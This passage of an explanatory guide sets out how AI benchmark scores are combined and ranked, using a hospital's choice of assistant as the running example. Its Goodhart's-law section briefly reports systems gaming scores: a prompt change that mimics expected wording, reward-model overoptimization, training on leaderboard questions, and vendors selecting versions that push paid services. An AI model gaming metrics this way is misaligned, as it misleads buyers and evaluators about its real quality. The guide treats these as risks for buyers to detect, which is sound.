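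The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Predictions from the mean of the eleven alone accounted for 77% of the variation. Predictions from three factors accounted for 81%, and the typical error fell from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. Mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so by this test a single index misses some information that helps predict scores.

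The results disagree because the tests have different standards, so a modest pattern can improve prediction without counting as a factor. A pattern counts as a factor only if it is larger than anything chance would be likely to produce across the whole table, which is hard with 96 rows. It can improve prediction just by reducing the error slightly but consistently.

Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the index did, so what the index misses isn't specifically economic. The result depends on the method, though. The gain from using three factors appeared with linear models, which fitted best, but reversed with models based on decision trees. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of what distinguishes models, but that leaderboards should still report the benchmarks separately.

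Haznitrama and colleagues found a more extreme example when they gave ten models puzzles adapted from neuropsychology. The overall puzzle score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on one part, in which models had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but a buyer who needed this skill would have to test for it directly.

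### Close contenders

Much of the agreement between tests comes from comparing new models with old ones and large models with small ones. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard of open models appeared largely to reflect model size. These differences don't help a hospital choose an assistant from a shortlist of recent models with similar scores, and the correlation between tests can be much lower within such a group.

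Statisticians call this range restriction. Let $x$ be a model's index score and $y$ its score on some other dimension, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across all models. If the relationship is a straight line,

$$y = r\,x + e$$

where the scatter $e$ has variance $1-r^2$. Now keep only a shortlist on which the standard deviation of the index is $u$ instead of 1. The part of $y$ that follows the index shrinks in proportion, but the scatter stays as large as before. The correlation within the shortlist is

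$$r_u=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With $r=0.73$ and $u=0.25$, this gives 0.1825 / 0.707, or about 0.26.

| Shortlist's spread on the index, compared with all models | Correlation with the other dimension | Chance that the higher-scoring of two models is also better on that dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.73 | 76% |
| Half | 0.47 | 66% |
| A quarter | 0.26 | 58% |
| A tenth | 0.11 | 53% |

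The last column assumes that scores follow bell curves. On the same assumption, the correlation has a simple meaning for a buyer. Picking the model with the best index score brings, on average, a fraction $r$ of the improvement on the other dimension that the buyer would get by choosing on that dimension directly. That is 73% across all models but 26% on the narrow shortlist. (Epoch's 0.73 is a rank correlation and the formula is for the ordinary kind, so these numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real shortlist.)

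The low correlation matters in this example because the shortlisted models still differ on the other dimension. They have only a quarter of the usual spread on the index, but 71% of the usual spread on the other dimension. Some of that 71% is measurement error, and the rest is a real difference that the index doesn't show.

Leading models tend to be this close. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 were 1.25 units apart. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in mid-November 2026, four of the top five models scored between 59 and about 62, while the median for comparable models was 44.

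A model or setting with a slightly higher overall score can be worse for a particular use. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 61 on the overall index at its highest effort setting and about a point less at the next one down, but on a test of visual reasoning the lower setting got 33.4% and the higher one 28.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index, but on the firm's separate index for coding agents Neon scored 59 to Fable's 58, at less than half the cost per task.

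A shortlist of five models is too small to estimate the correlation reliably. A correlation of 0.26, for example, would have a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.9. With so few models, it is easier for a buyer to compare their scores on the dimensions that matter and see whether the index ranks them in the same order.

### Guessing and safety

An overall index can hide, for example, how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

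Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for four of the models below, as of October. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
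| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 50 | 4% |

The index scores are from November, except Argon's, which is from October. Carbon and Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the index, but Opus 5.5 guesses four to five times as often. In this small group, the guessing rate depends more on who made the model than on how capable it is. A low rate doesn't require much capability, since a model that declined every question would get 0%. On what appears to be an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

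Artificial Analysis does list AA-Omniscience among the nine evaluations in the current index. But the guessing rate is averaged twice before it reaches the index, first with accuracy to give the AA-Omniscience score, and then as part of that score with the eight others.

A comparison from September, on older versions of both the test and the index, shows how much the first round can hide. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the index and were also nearly tied on AA-Omniscience, with 42 and 43. The published accuracy and guessing rates imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

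| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | AA-Omniscience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 43 |

The scores are close to the number right minus the number wrong, so one wrong answer roughly cancels one right answer, but a user may weigh them differently. Suppose a wrong answer does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither. Argon is then worth $50-7.5\lambda$ and GPT-6 Astra $63-19\lambda$, so Argon is better whenever $\lambda$ is above about 1.1. If a doctor catches most mistakes, $\lambda$ may be well below that, and GPT-6 Astra's 13 extra right answers would outweigh its extra wrong ones. If a patient will act on the reply, $\lambda$ could easily be 5. Argon is then worth 12.5 and GPT-6 Astra −32, so the patient would be better off with no assistant than with GPT-6 Astra.

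Whether safety scores rise with capability depends on what the test measures. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of language models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Others had little relationship with it, and on some, more capable models scored worse because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

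Their results on calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, resemble the AA-Omniscience case. The Brier score, a common measure that also rewards a model for being right, correlated closely with capability, but a measure of calibration error alone did not. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the individual correlations may have changed. In more recent work on agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

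A hospital worried about made-up answers should therefore look up the guessing rate. A score for "honesty" or "trustworthiness" that also gives credit for correct answers may mostly repeat what the hospital already knows from the index.

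## Choose how to combine the results

Before a hospital picks an aggregation rule to turn its profiles into a ranking, it has to decide whether it can compare scores across dimensions and whether to let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. The common rules rest on different assumptions about both, and they rank different assistants first.

### Five aggregation rules

Let $q_{ik}$ be the score of candidate $i$ on dimension $k$, with $m$ candidates and $n$ dimensions. Most leaderboards use the weighted arithmetic mean, $\sum_k w_k\,q_{ik}$, where $w_k$ is the weight of dimension $k$. Gains on one dimension then offset losses on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a ten-point gain always offsets a ten-point loss, whether the loss is from 90 to 80 or from 10 to 0.

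The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, with the weights as powers:

$$G_i=\prod_k q_{ik}^{\,w_k}$$

In a geometric mean with equal weights, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Losing a point from a low score therefore lowers the result more than losing a point from a high one, and a zero on any dimension makes the result zero.

The minimum allows no compensation at all:

$$L_i=\min_k q_{ik}$$

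It also gives no credit for improving anything except the worst score.

Two other rules use only the order of the candidates on each dimension. The mean win rate compares a candidate with every other candidate on every dimension and takes the share of these comparisons that it wins:

$$W_i=\frac{1}{(m-1)\,n}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\,q_{ik}>q_{jk}\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Without ties, the formula gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting method in which voters give each candidate one point for every rival they rank below it.

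Under pairwise majority, candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ if it is better on more dimensions than it is worse:

$$\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\,q_{ik}>q_{jk}\,]\;>\;\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\,q_{jk}>q_{ik}\,]$$

With equal weights, the five rules give these results for the hospital's three assistants:

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | 75 | 74 | A and B tie |
| Geometric mean | 71.2 | 74.4 | 72.7 | B |
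| Minimum | 40 | 60 | 56 | B |
| Mean win rate | 75% | 50% | 25% | A |
| Pairwise majority | beats B and C | beats C | beats neither | A |

A does best under the last two rules because it leads on accuracy, safety and speed. These rules count its score of 40 on declining to guess only as last place, so a score of 79 would count the same.

Adding weights to the vote doesn't fix this. Under the hospital's weights for unreviewed replies, the three dimensions A wins have a combined weight of 0.6, so A still beats both B and C by 0.6 to 0.4. Yet the weighted mean puts A more than ten points behind C. If the hospital trusts its scores enough to think 40 is much worse than 80, it shouldn't use a rule that ignores the size of the difference.

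### Can the scores share a scale?

Suppose the hospital adopts a stricter standard for speed, which halves every assistant's speed score. The assistants are the same and so is their order on speed, but two of the rules now rank them differently:

| Rule | Before | After halving the speed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A 75, B 75, C 74 | B 67.5, C 67.0, A 65.6 |
| Geometric mean | B 74.4, C 72.7, A 71.2 | B 62.6, C 61.1, A 59.8 |
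| Minimum | B 60, C 56, A 40 | A 37.5, B 30, C 28 |
| Mean win rate and pairwise majority | A, B, C | A, B, C |

With the arithmetic mean, halving the speed scores has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight on speed, so a weight means little unless the evaluator also explains the scale. Using the minimum requires a stronger assumption, that a 40 for speed is as bad as a 40 for declining to guess. Under the minimum, halving the speed scores makes speed every model's worst dimension, and A goes from last to first.

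The geometric mean keeps the same order because it falls by 16% for all three. But the order can change if a scale's zero moves. If the hospital instead subtracted 50 from every safety score, the arithmetic means would all fall by 12.5 and keep their order, while A would rise from last to second on the geometric mean, just behind B.

The geometric mean therefore suits quantities with a natural zero, such as time, money and energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean for scores on seven benchmarks and the geometric mean for the energy each benchmark takes. With a plain sum, the benchmarks with the longest answers would dominate the energy figure. With the geometric mean, changing the number of questions in a benchmark rescales every model's result equally, so the ranking stays the same. The choice hardly mattered here, since rankings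 by the sum and by the geometric mean had correlations of 0.985 to 0.995.

Two percentages may not share a scale either. In an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on a set of multiple-choice questions when a program looked for the answer in the text it wrote, and 86.6% on the same questions when the scoring used the probabilities it assigned to the options. If two tests are scored by different methods, their average partly reflects those methods.

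Evaluators often rescale each dimension so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. The scores then depend on who else is in the comparison, and a single zero makes a candidate's geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI on three metrics, replaces each zero with $10^{-9}$ before taking the geometric mean. But an organisation that came first on two metrics and last on the third would still get $(10^{-9})^{1/3}=0.001$, even if the gap between first and last on the third metric was tiny.

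### Should a high score make up for a low one?

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, suggest asking whether failure on one dimension undermines the result on another. If it does, they call the dimensions serial and recommend using the lowest score as the cautious default. For example, a coherent answer is no use if it is false, and neither is a helpful one if it helps someone commit a crime. If failures are independent, as with a model's performance in English and in Spanish, the dimensions are parallel, and a rule that gives credit for each result is reasonable.

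They illustrate the difference between the mean and the minimum with a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is 0.79 and the minimum is 0.41. A buyer who needs true answers would learn more from the minimum.

Whether dimensions are serial can depend on the use. The speed of a reply is worthless if the answer is made up and a patient acts on it, but a doctor who catches the error loses only a little time.

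If the hospital takes the minimum, it should leave out speed, because a slow reply can still be accurate and safe. Speed is the lowest score for both B (60) and C (56). The minimum of the other three scores is 40 for A, 80 for B and 70 for C. That favours B, but the weighted mean for unreviewed replies slightly favours C, so the choice between them depends on whether C's 95 for declining to guess should make up for its 70 for accuracy.

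Even for serial dimensions, the minimum can overstate performance. Suppose a reply is useful only if it is both accurate and safe, and each is true of 80% of replies. If the failures are independent, only 64% of replies are useful. The share reaches the minimum, 80%, only if the same replies are both inaccurate and unsafe. When scores are success rates and failures are independent, the geometric mean with equal weights is a better rule than the minimum, because it ranks systems in the same order as the product of their scores.

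*When benchmark inferences do not compose* questions whether the results form a chain at all, which weakest-link reasoning requires. For example, a test of a base model on legal questions and a trial in which lawyers check a finished product's memos may both be sound, but the conclusion drawn from the trial may not depend on the test result.

Rules between the minimum and the mean are also available. Gilda and Gilda recommend a family called ordered weighted averages, which attach weights to positions instead of dimensions. Sort a candidate's scores from highest to lowest, so that $q_{i(1)}$ is the best, and compute

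$$O_i=\sum_{r=1}^{n} v_r\,q_{i(r)},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n}(n-r)\,v_r$$

The weights $v_r$ add up to 1. $\rho$ measures pessimism and is 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the plain mean and 0 for the maximum. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from the best score to the worst, $\rho$ is 0.67, and assistant B gets 72, C gets 67.9 and A gets 66.

Gilda and Gilda want evaluators to declare $\rho$ instead of using the mean by default. That would help, but $\rho$ alone doesn't determine the rule. Averaging only the best and worst scores also gives a $\rho$ of 0.5, and it puts C first with 75.5, although C has the lowest plain mean. Evaluators therefore need to publish the weights, not just $\rho$.

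The choice between these rules matters more on some leaderboards than on others. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, compares four ways of combining three category scores for 26 models. Its default is the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which penalises a low score more heavily than the geometric mean does. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. Taking the lowest of the three scores changed the ranking more, and the correlation between that ranking and the default was 0.945 at one text length and 0.988 at a longer one.

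Gilda and Gilda found larger changes on HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard with 54 models and ten tasks. The rankings by mean score and by minimum score had a correlation of 0.89, but one model moved 21 places between them, and no model was in the top five of both.

This result is probably due in large part to the tasks' different scales. One HELM Lite task is translation, measured with BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation. A good translation can use different words from the reference, so BLEU scores are usually far below 1, and the top models got only about 0.26. Translation was therefore typically their lowest score, so ranking them by their minimum score largely meant ranking them by translation.

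### When metrics or tasks vote

Rules that use only rankings avoid the problem of scales. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the mean with rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. It treats the models as candidates and each task or metric as a voter that ranks them.

Voting has a well-known limit, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s. Suppose there are at least two voters and three candidates. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

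- If every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two, and not on any other candidate.
- No single voter always decides the result.

A ranking is consistent if, whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A also ranks above C. Pairwise majority meets the three conditions but doesn't always give a consistent ranking. The mean win rate always does, but it breaks the second condition.

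The arithmetic mean can avoid Arrow's theorem because it uses the sizes of the differences between scores as well as their order. But the sizes must be comparable across dimensions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if they aren't.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both problems in HELM MMLU, which has results for 23 older models on 57 academic subjects. It records how long each model took and how much it wrote as well as its accuracy. Here are three models on the subject of formal logic:

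| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and shorter answers. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another by two metrics to one, so a majority vote across the metrics doesn't produce a best model.

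Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They tried every set of three metrics from a list of six with every trio of models that had complete results, and they counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle. Cycles therefore exist in most subjects, but a typical comparison may not contain one.

They tested rankings based on average rank, which is equivalent to the mean win rate, by ranking the 15 most accurate models on accuracy, time and length, then adding one more model. In 44 of 57 subjects, the addition changed the order of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's.

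The same can happen to the hospital. Suppose three more vendors enter, each with an assistant that scores about 60 on accuracy, declining to guess and safety, and about 50 on speed. All three are worse than B and C on every dimension, but better than A at declining to guess. Against them, B wins every comparison and A wins three in four. B's win rate rises from 50% to 80% while A's stays at 75%, so B overtakes A because of three products that nobody would buy. (A vendor could also manipulate the votes directly by training on the benchmark's data, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses.)

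### When voting gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and real metrics don't produce every possible set. Gordienko and colleagues tested three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. (For two of them, including the best known, the guarantee requires an odd number of metrics.)

In the best-known pattern, called single-peaked, the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the line might run from small models to large ones, with the smallest ranked highest on speed and the largest on accuracy. In the second pattern, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. In the third, any two metrics rank at most one pair of models in a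 different order.

The team combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. In 1,620, at least one of the three patterns held in every subject. Majority voting can also produce a consistent ranking without any of these patterns. Across all settings and subjects, it produced one in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

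These figures depend heavily on which metrics are used. Four of the six were versions of accuracy that differed mainly in how much extra text or variation in format they allowed. With only those four, single-peakedness held in all subjects in 99% of settings, but combining four versions of the same measurement doesn't require a sophisticated rule. When a metric set included time or length, the share fell to 33%. With one accuracy metric plus both time and length, majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases. The 41% also depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, and fell to about 30% when they broke them at random.

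If majority voting gives no consistent ranking, a buyer can still use the comparisons. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, the buyer should take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose within that group by what matters for the application. They tried this on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets on which they compared seven classification methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time:

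| Result of majority voting | Datasets |
|---|---|
| A consistent ranking | 40 |
| No consistent ranking, but one method beats all others | 21 |
| Neither, but a shortlist smaller than the full set | 18 |
| No narrowing at all | 1 |

The winner is also less sensitive to noise than the full ranking. In random redraws of the HELM MMLU test questions, the original winner still beat every other model 87.1% of the time, while the full ranking stayed the same 75.6% of the time.

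A consistent ranking may still be wrong for the buyer. The hospital's four dimensions are single-peaked along the line A, B, C, and majority voting gives the consistent ranking A, B, C, but A is the worst of the three for unreviewed replies.

### How much depends on the weights

If every test ranks the models in the same order, the weights can't change that order. The more the tests disagree, the more the weights matter. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this relationship on seven benchmarks that average their scores.

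They imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task towards what guessing would achieve, but shouldn't change which models are better at it. If $\alpha_k$ is the share of answers left alone on task $k$, and $c$ is a constant that is the same for every model, the new total for model $i$ is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,q_{ik}+c$$

The shares $\alpha_k$ act exactly like weights, so the experiment also shows how far new weights could change a ranking.

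Zhang and Hardt used an algorithm to search for the shares that changed each ranking most. The size of the change correlated at 0.96 with how much the tasks disagreed. The search reversed the order of 12% of all model pairs on SuperGLUE, whose language tasks mostly agree, and 54% on the more varied OpenLLM leaderboard.

These are worst cases, in which the search could remove nearly all of a task's influence. But even when the search had to keep at least half of each task's answers, 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs changed order, and one of its 100 models moved about 45 places.

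They also tested eleven benchmarks that use win rates, adding weaker models to a ranking of the top fifth. The relationship with disagreement was weaker, at 0.61, partly because of missing scores. On more than half of the benchmarks, the search could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

Stability alone isn't a good reason to choose a benchmark, since 100 copies of the same task would give a perfectly stable ranking. A buyer learns more from tests that rank models differently, but an evaluator who combines them has to justify the weights.

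### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine evaluations, one of which contributes two separate scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October. It gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis also publishes the earlier weights, so the two versions can stand side by side:

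| Component | What it tests | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across several business apps | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 10% | removed |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | not included | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% | 10% |
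| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | removed |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at the command line | not included | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10% (harder questions) |
| AA-Omniscience: accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% | 10% (revised) |
| AA-Omniscience: not guessing | Declining instead of answering wrongly | 5% | 5% (revised) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 10% (refined version) |
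| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | removed |

Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in September. One of those updates dropped a science test on which the best models had stopped improving, and gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A later revision moved 30% of the weight to tests that were new to the index. In version 5, tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index.

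The revision changed a widely quoted comparison between the leading model and the best model with open weights (one whose files anyone can download, now or soon). The gap was 3 points in version 4.3 and 12 points in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

More than half of that gap comes from the two new tests. Opus 5.5 led Kimi by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by at least 18 on FrontierCode. Each test counts for 15% of the score, so these leads add 3.75 and at least 2.7 points to the gap. The harder, more private tests may have revealed a difference that the old ones missed. But a reader who compared the two published gaps without knowing about the revision would think that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

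The weights also depend on how the firm converts its scales. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. Artificial Analysis turns a rating $E$ into a score from 0 to 1 with

$$\frac{E-500}{2000}$$

and cuts off anything outside that range. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, and a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index. If the firm had divided by 1000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points, although the official weight would still be 15%.

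In some of the index's tests, good work on a task does little to make up for certain failures. An attempt at a FrontierCode task scores zero if it fails any essential check, and an AutomationBench task scores zero if the model does something the task forbids. Across tests, though, a high score can offset a low one without limit. The guessing rate has its own weight of 5%, so the 48-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is worth 2.4 points on the index, and a 16-point lead on FrontierCode makes up for it. With the hospital's weight of 40% for declining to guess, the same difference would be worth 19.2 points.

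When version 5 came out, six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations. Opus 5.5 led three, while Kimi, 12 points behind overall, scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The index doesn't include cost. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, and Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04.

Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs, shows the total beside separate figures for the four categories. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for fields such as law, finance and healthcare, each with its own tests and weights. The healthcare index is a better starting point for the hospital than the general one, but the hospital would still have to check how much weight the index gives to declining to guess.

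## Work out what optimising the score will do

Once buyers choose by a published score, developers will try to raise it. A hospital that relies on the score needs to know what it will get if they succeed. Manheim and Garrabrant call their four variants of Goodhart's law regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can happen at once, but each has a different sign that a buyer can notice.

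### Regressional: the leader was also lucky

Part of any test result is luck, such as which questions the testers happened to choose. The system at the top of a ranking is probably good, but probably also luckier than the rest, so its real lead is likely smaller than the published one.

A short derivation shows how much smaller. Write a system's score as $S=G+Z$, where $G$ is its real merit and $Z$ is luck, which averages zero and has nothing to do with merit. Suppose both follow bell curves. Now look for the fraction $b$ that leaves no covariance between the score and $G-bS$, the part of merit that $bS$ fails to predict:

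$$\mathrm{Cov}(G-bS,\,S)=\mathrm{Var}(G)-b\,[\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)]=0$$

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With bell curves, zero covariance means that the score carries no further information about the remainder. If the field's average is $\mu$, the expected merit of a system that scores $s$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid S=s]=\mu+b\,(s-\mu)$$

The fraction $b$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. If $b$ is two thirds, we should expect a system that scores 6 points above average to be 4 points better than average.

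A buyer can estimate $b$ roughly. On a test of 500 questions, a system that gets 80% right has a standard error of 1.8 points, which is a variance of 3.2. If the scores of comparable systems have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, their variance is 9.6, so about a third of it is luck. (This overstates the luck somewhat, because systems that answer the same questions share part of it.)

Shrinking every lead by the same fraction doesn't change the order, so the leader is still the best choice. The order can change if some results are noisier than others. A 6-point lead shrinks to 4 points on a test where two thirds of the variance in scores comes from real differences, while a 5-point lead shrinks to only 4.5 on a longer test where nine tenths does.

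Developers increase the effect of luck on a published score when they test many versions and report the best. If 20 versions were equally good and their random errors were independent, the highest score on the 500-question test would be about 3.3 points too high on average.

Regressional Goodhart shows up when the top model is retested on new questions and its score falls back towards the other models' scores. Readers can allow for this in advance if they know how noisy the scores are, but benchmark papers rarely give that information. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

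### Extremal: high scores outside the tested range

People trust a score because it matched the goal for the systems they checked. Optimising hard for the score can produce systems unlike any of those, and the score may not match the goal for them. The score may have been a simplification that was good enough only for ordinary systems, or the relationship between the score and the goal may change at the extremes.

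*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers without limit, even when they are far longer than any reader wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in other experiments.

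A buyer should suspect extremal Goodhart when the score keeps rising but an independent measure levels off or falls, especially if some feature of the systems, such as output length, is now well outside its earlier range. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider the regressional variant the easiest to correct, because a Bayesian estimate of merit already includes the shrinkage. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because past data can't show how far to shrink the score of a system unlike any in the data.

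### Causal: raising the score without what used to raise it

Choosing a system with a high score is different from changing a system to raise its score. Suppose assistants that cite medical sources have so far been more accurate, because careful developers worked on both citations and accuracy. A hospital that picks an assistant with citations will probably get an accurate one, but a developer who adds citations to an inaccurate assistant does not make it more accurate.

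*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case, reported by Wahi the same year, in which a change to a system's prompt raised its score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system scored higher by mimicking the expected wording, and was no more precise at identifying defects.

A change in the score while other measures of the same quality don't change is a sign of gaming. If an assistant has really become more accurate, the doctors who review its drafts should make fewer corrections.

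### Adversarial: someone else wants something else

In the adversarial variant, the people whose systems are under test have goals of their own. In the first of two cases that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, the cobra effect, the buyer's reward gives people a reason to manipulate the measure. The name comes from a story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Developers who train on a leaderboard's questions are doing something similar.

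In the second case, the other party exploits how the buyer selects. Suppose the score ignores how often an assistant recommends its vendor's paid services, but graders give extra marks for a polished style. The vendor builds several versions and submits only those that combine polish with frequent recommendations. Picking the highest score favours polish, so the hospital also gets the frequent recommendations, although the two traits were unrelated until the vendor chose which versions to submit.

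The buyer can look for gains that appear on the published test but not on one the vendor couldn't see. Gains that began when the score started to affect sales are also suspicious.

### When further optimisation is useless and when it is harmful

Even when nobody cheats, the effect of choosing ever higher scores depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same goal-plus-error model as Majka and El-Mhamdi, and keep only the systems whose measure exceeds a cut-off. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped that assumption, which gives the last row here:

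| Goal | Error | What a rising cut-off does to the expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | It keeps rising |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential | It rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Between fixed limits | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average of all systems |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps rising, and the measure becomes a better guide |
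| Exponential | Power law, with the largest errors where the goal is lowest | It falls towards the minimum |

In the second row, more optimisation is useless but not harmful. When an exponentially distributed error exceeds a given level, the average amount by which it does so is the same however high that level is. Once the cut-off is higher than the goal alone could reach, raising it further increases only the error.

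If errors follow a power law, very large errors are more common, because doubling the size of an error only divides its probability by a fixed number. Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 100. A perfect system needs an error of at least 99 to pass and a useless one needs at least 100, so the perfect system is hardly more likely to pass. The systems that pass are little better than systems picked at random, and a lower cut-off would select better ones.

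The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between goal and measure disappears among the top systems, and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) classify the law by what happens to the goal itself. They call it benign if the goal still reaches its maximum although the correlation vanishes, weak if the expected goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The third row is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

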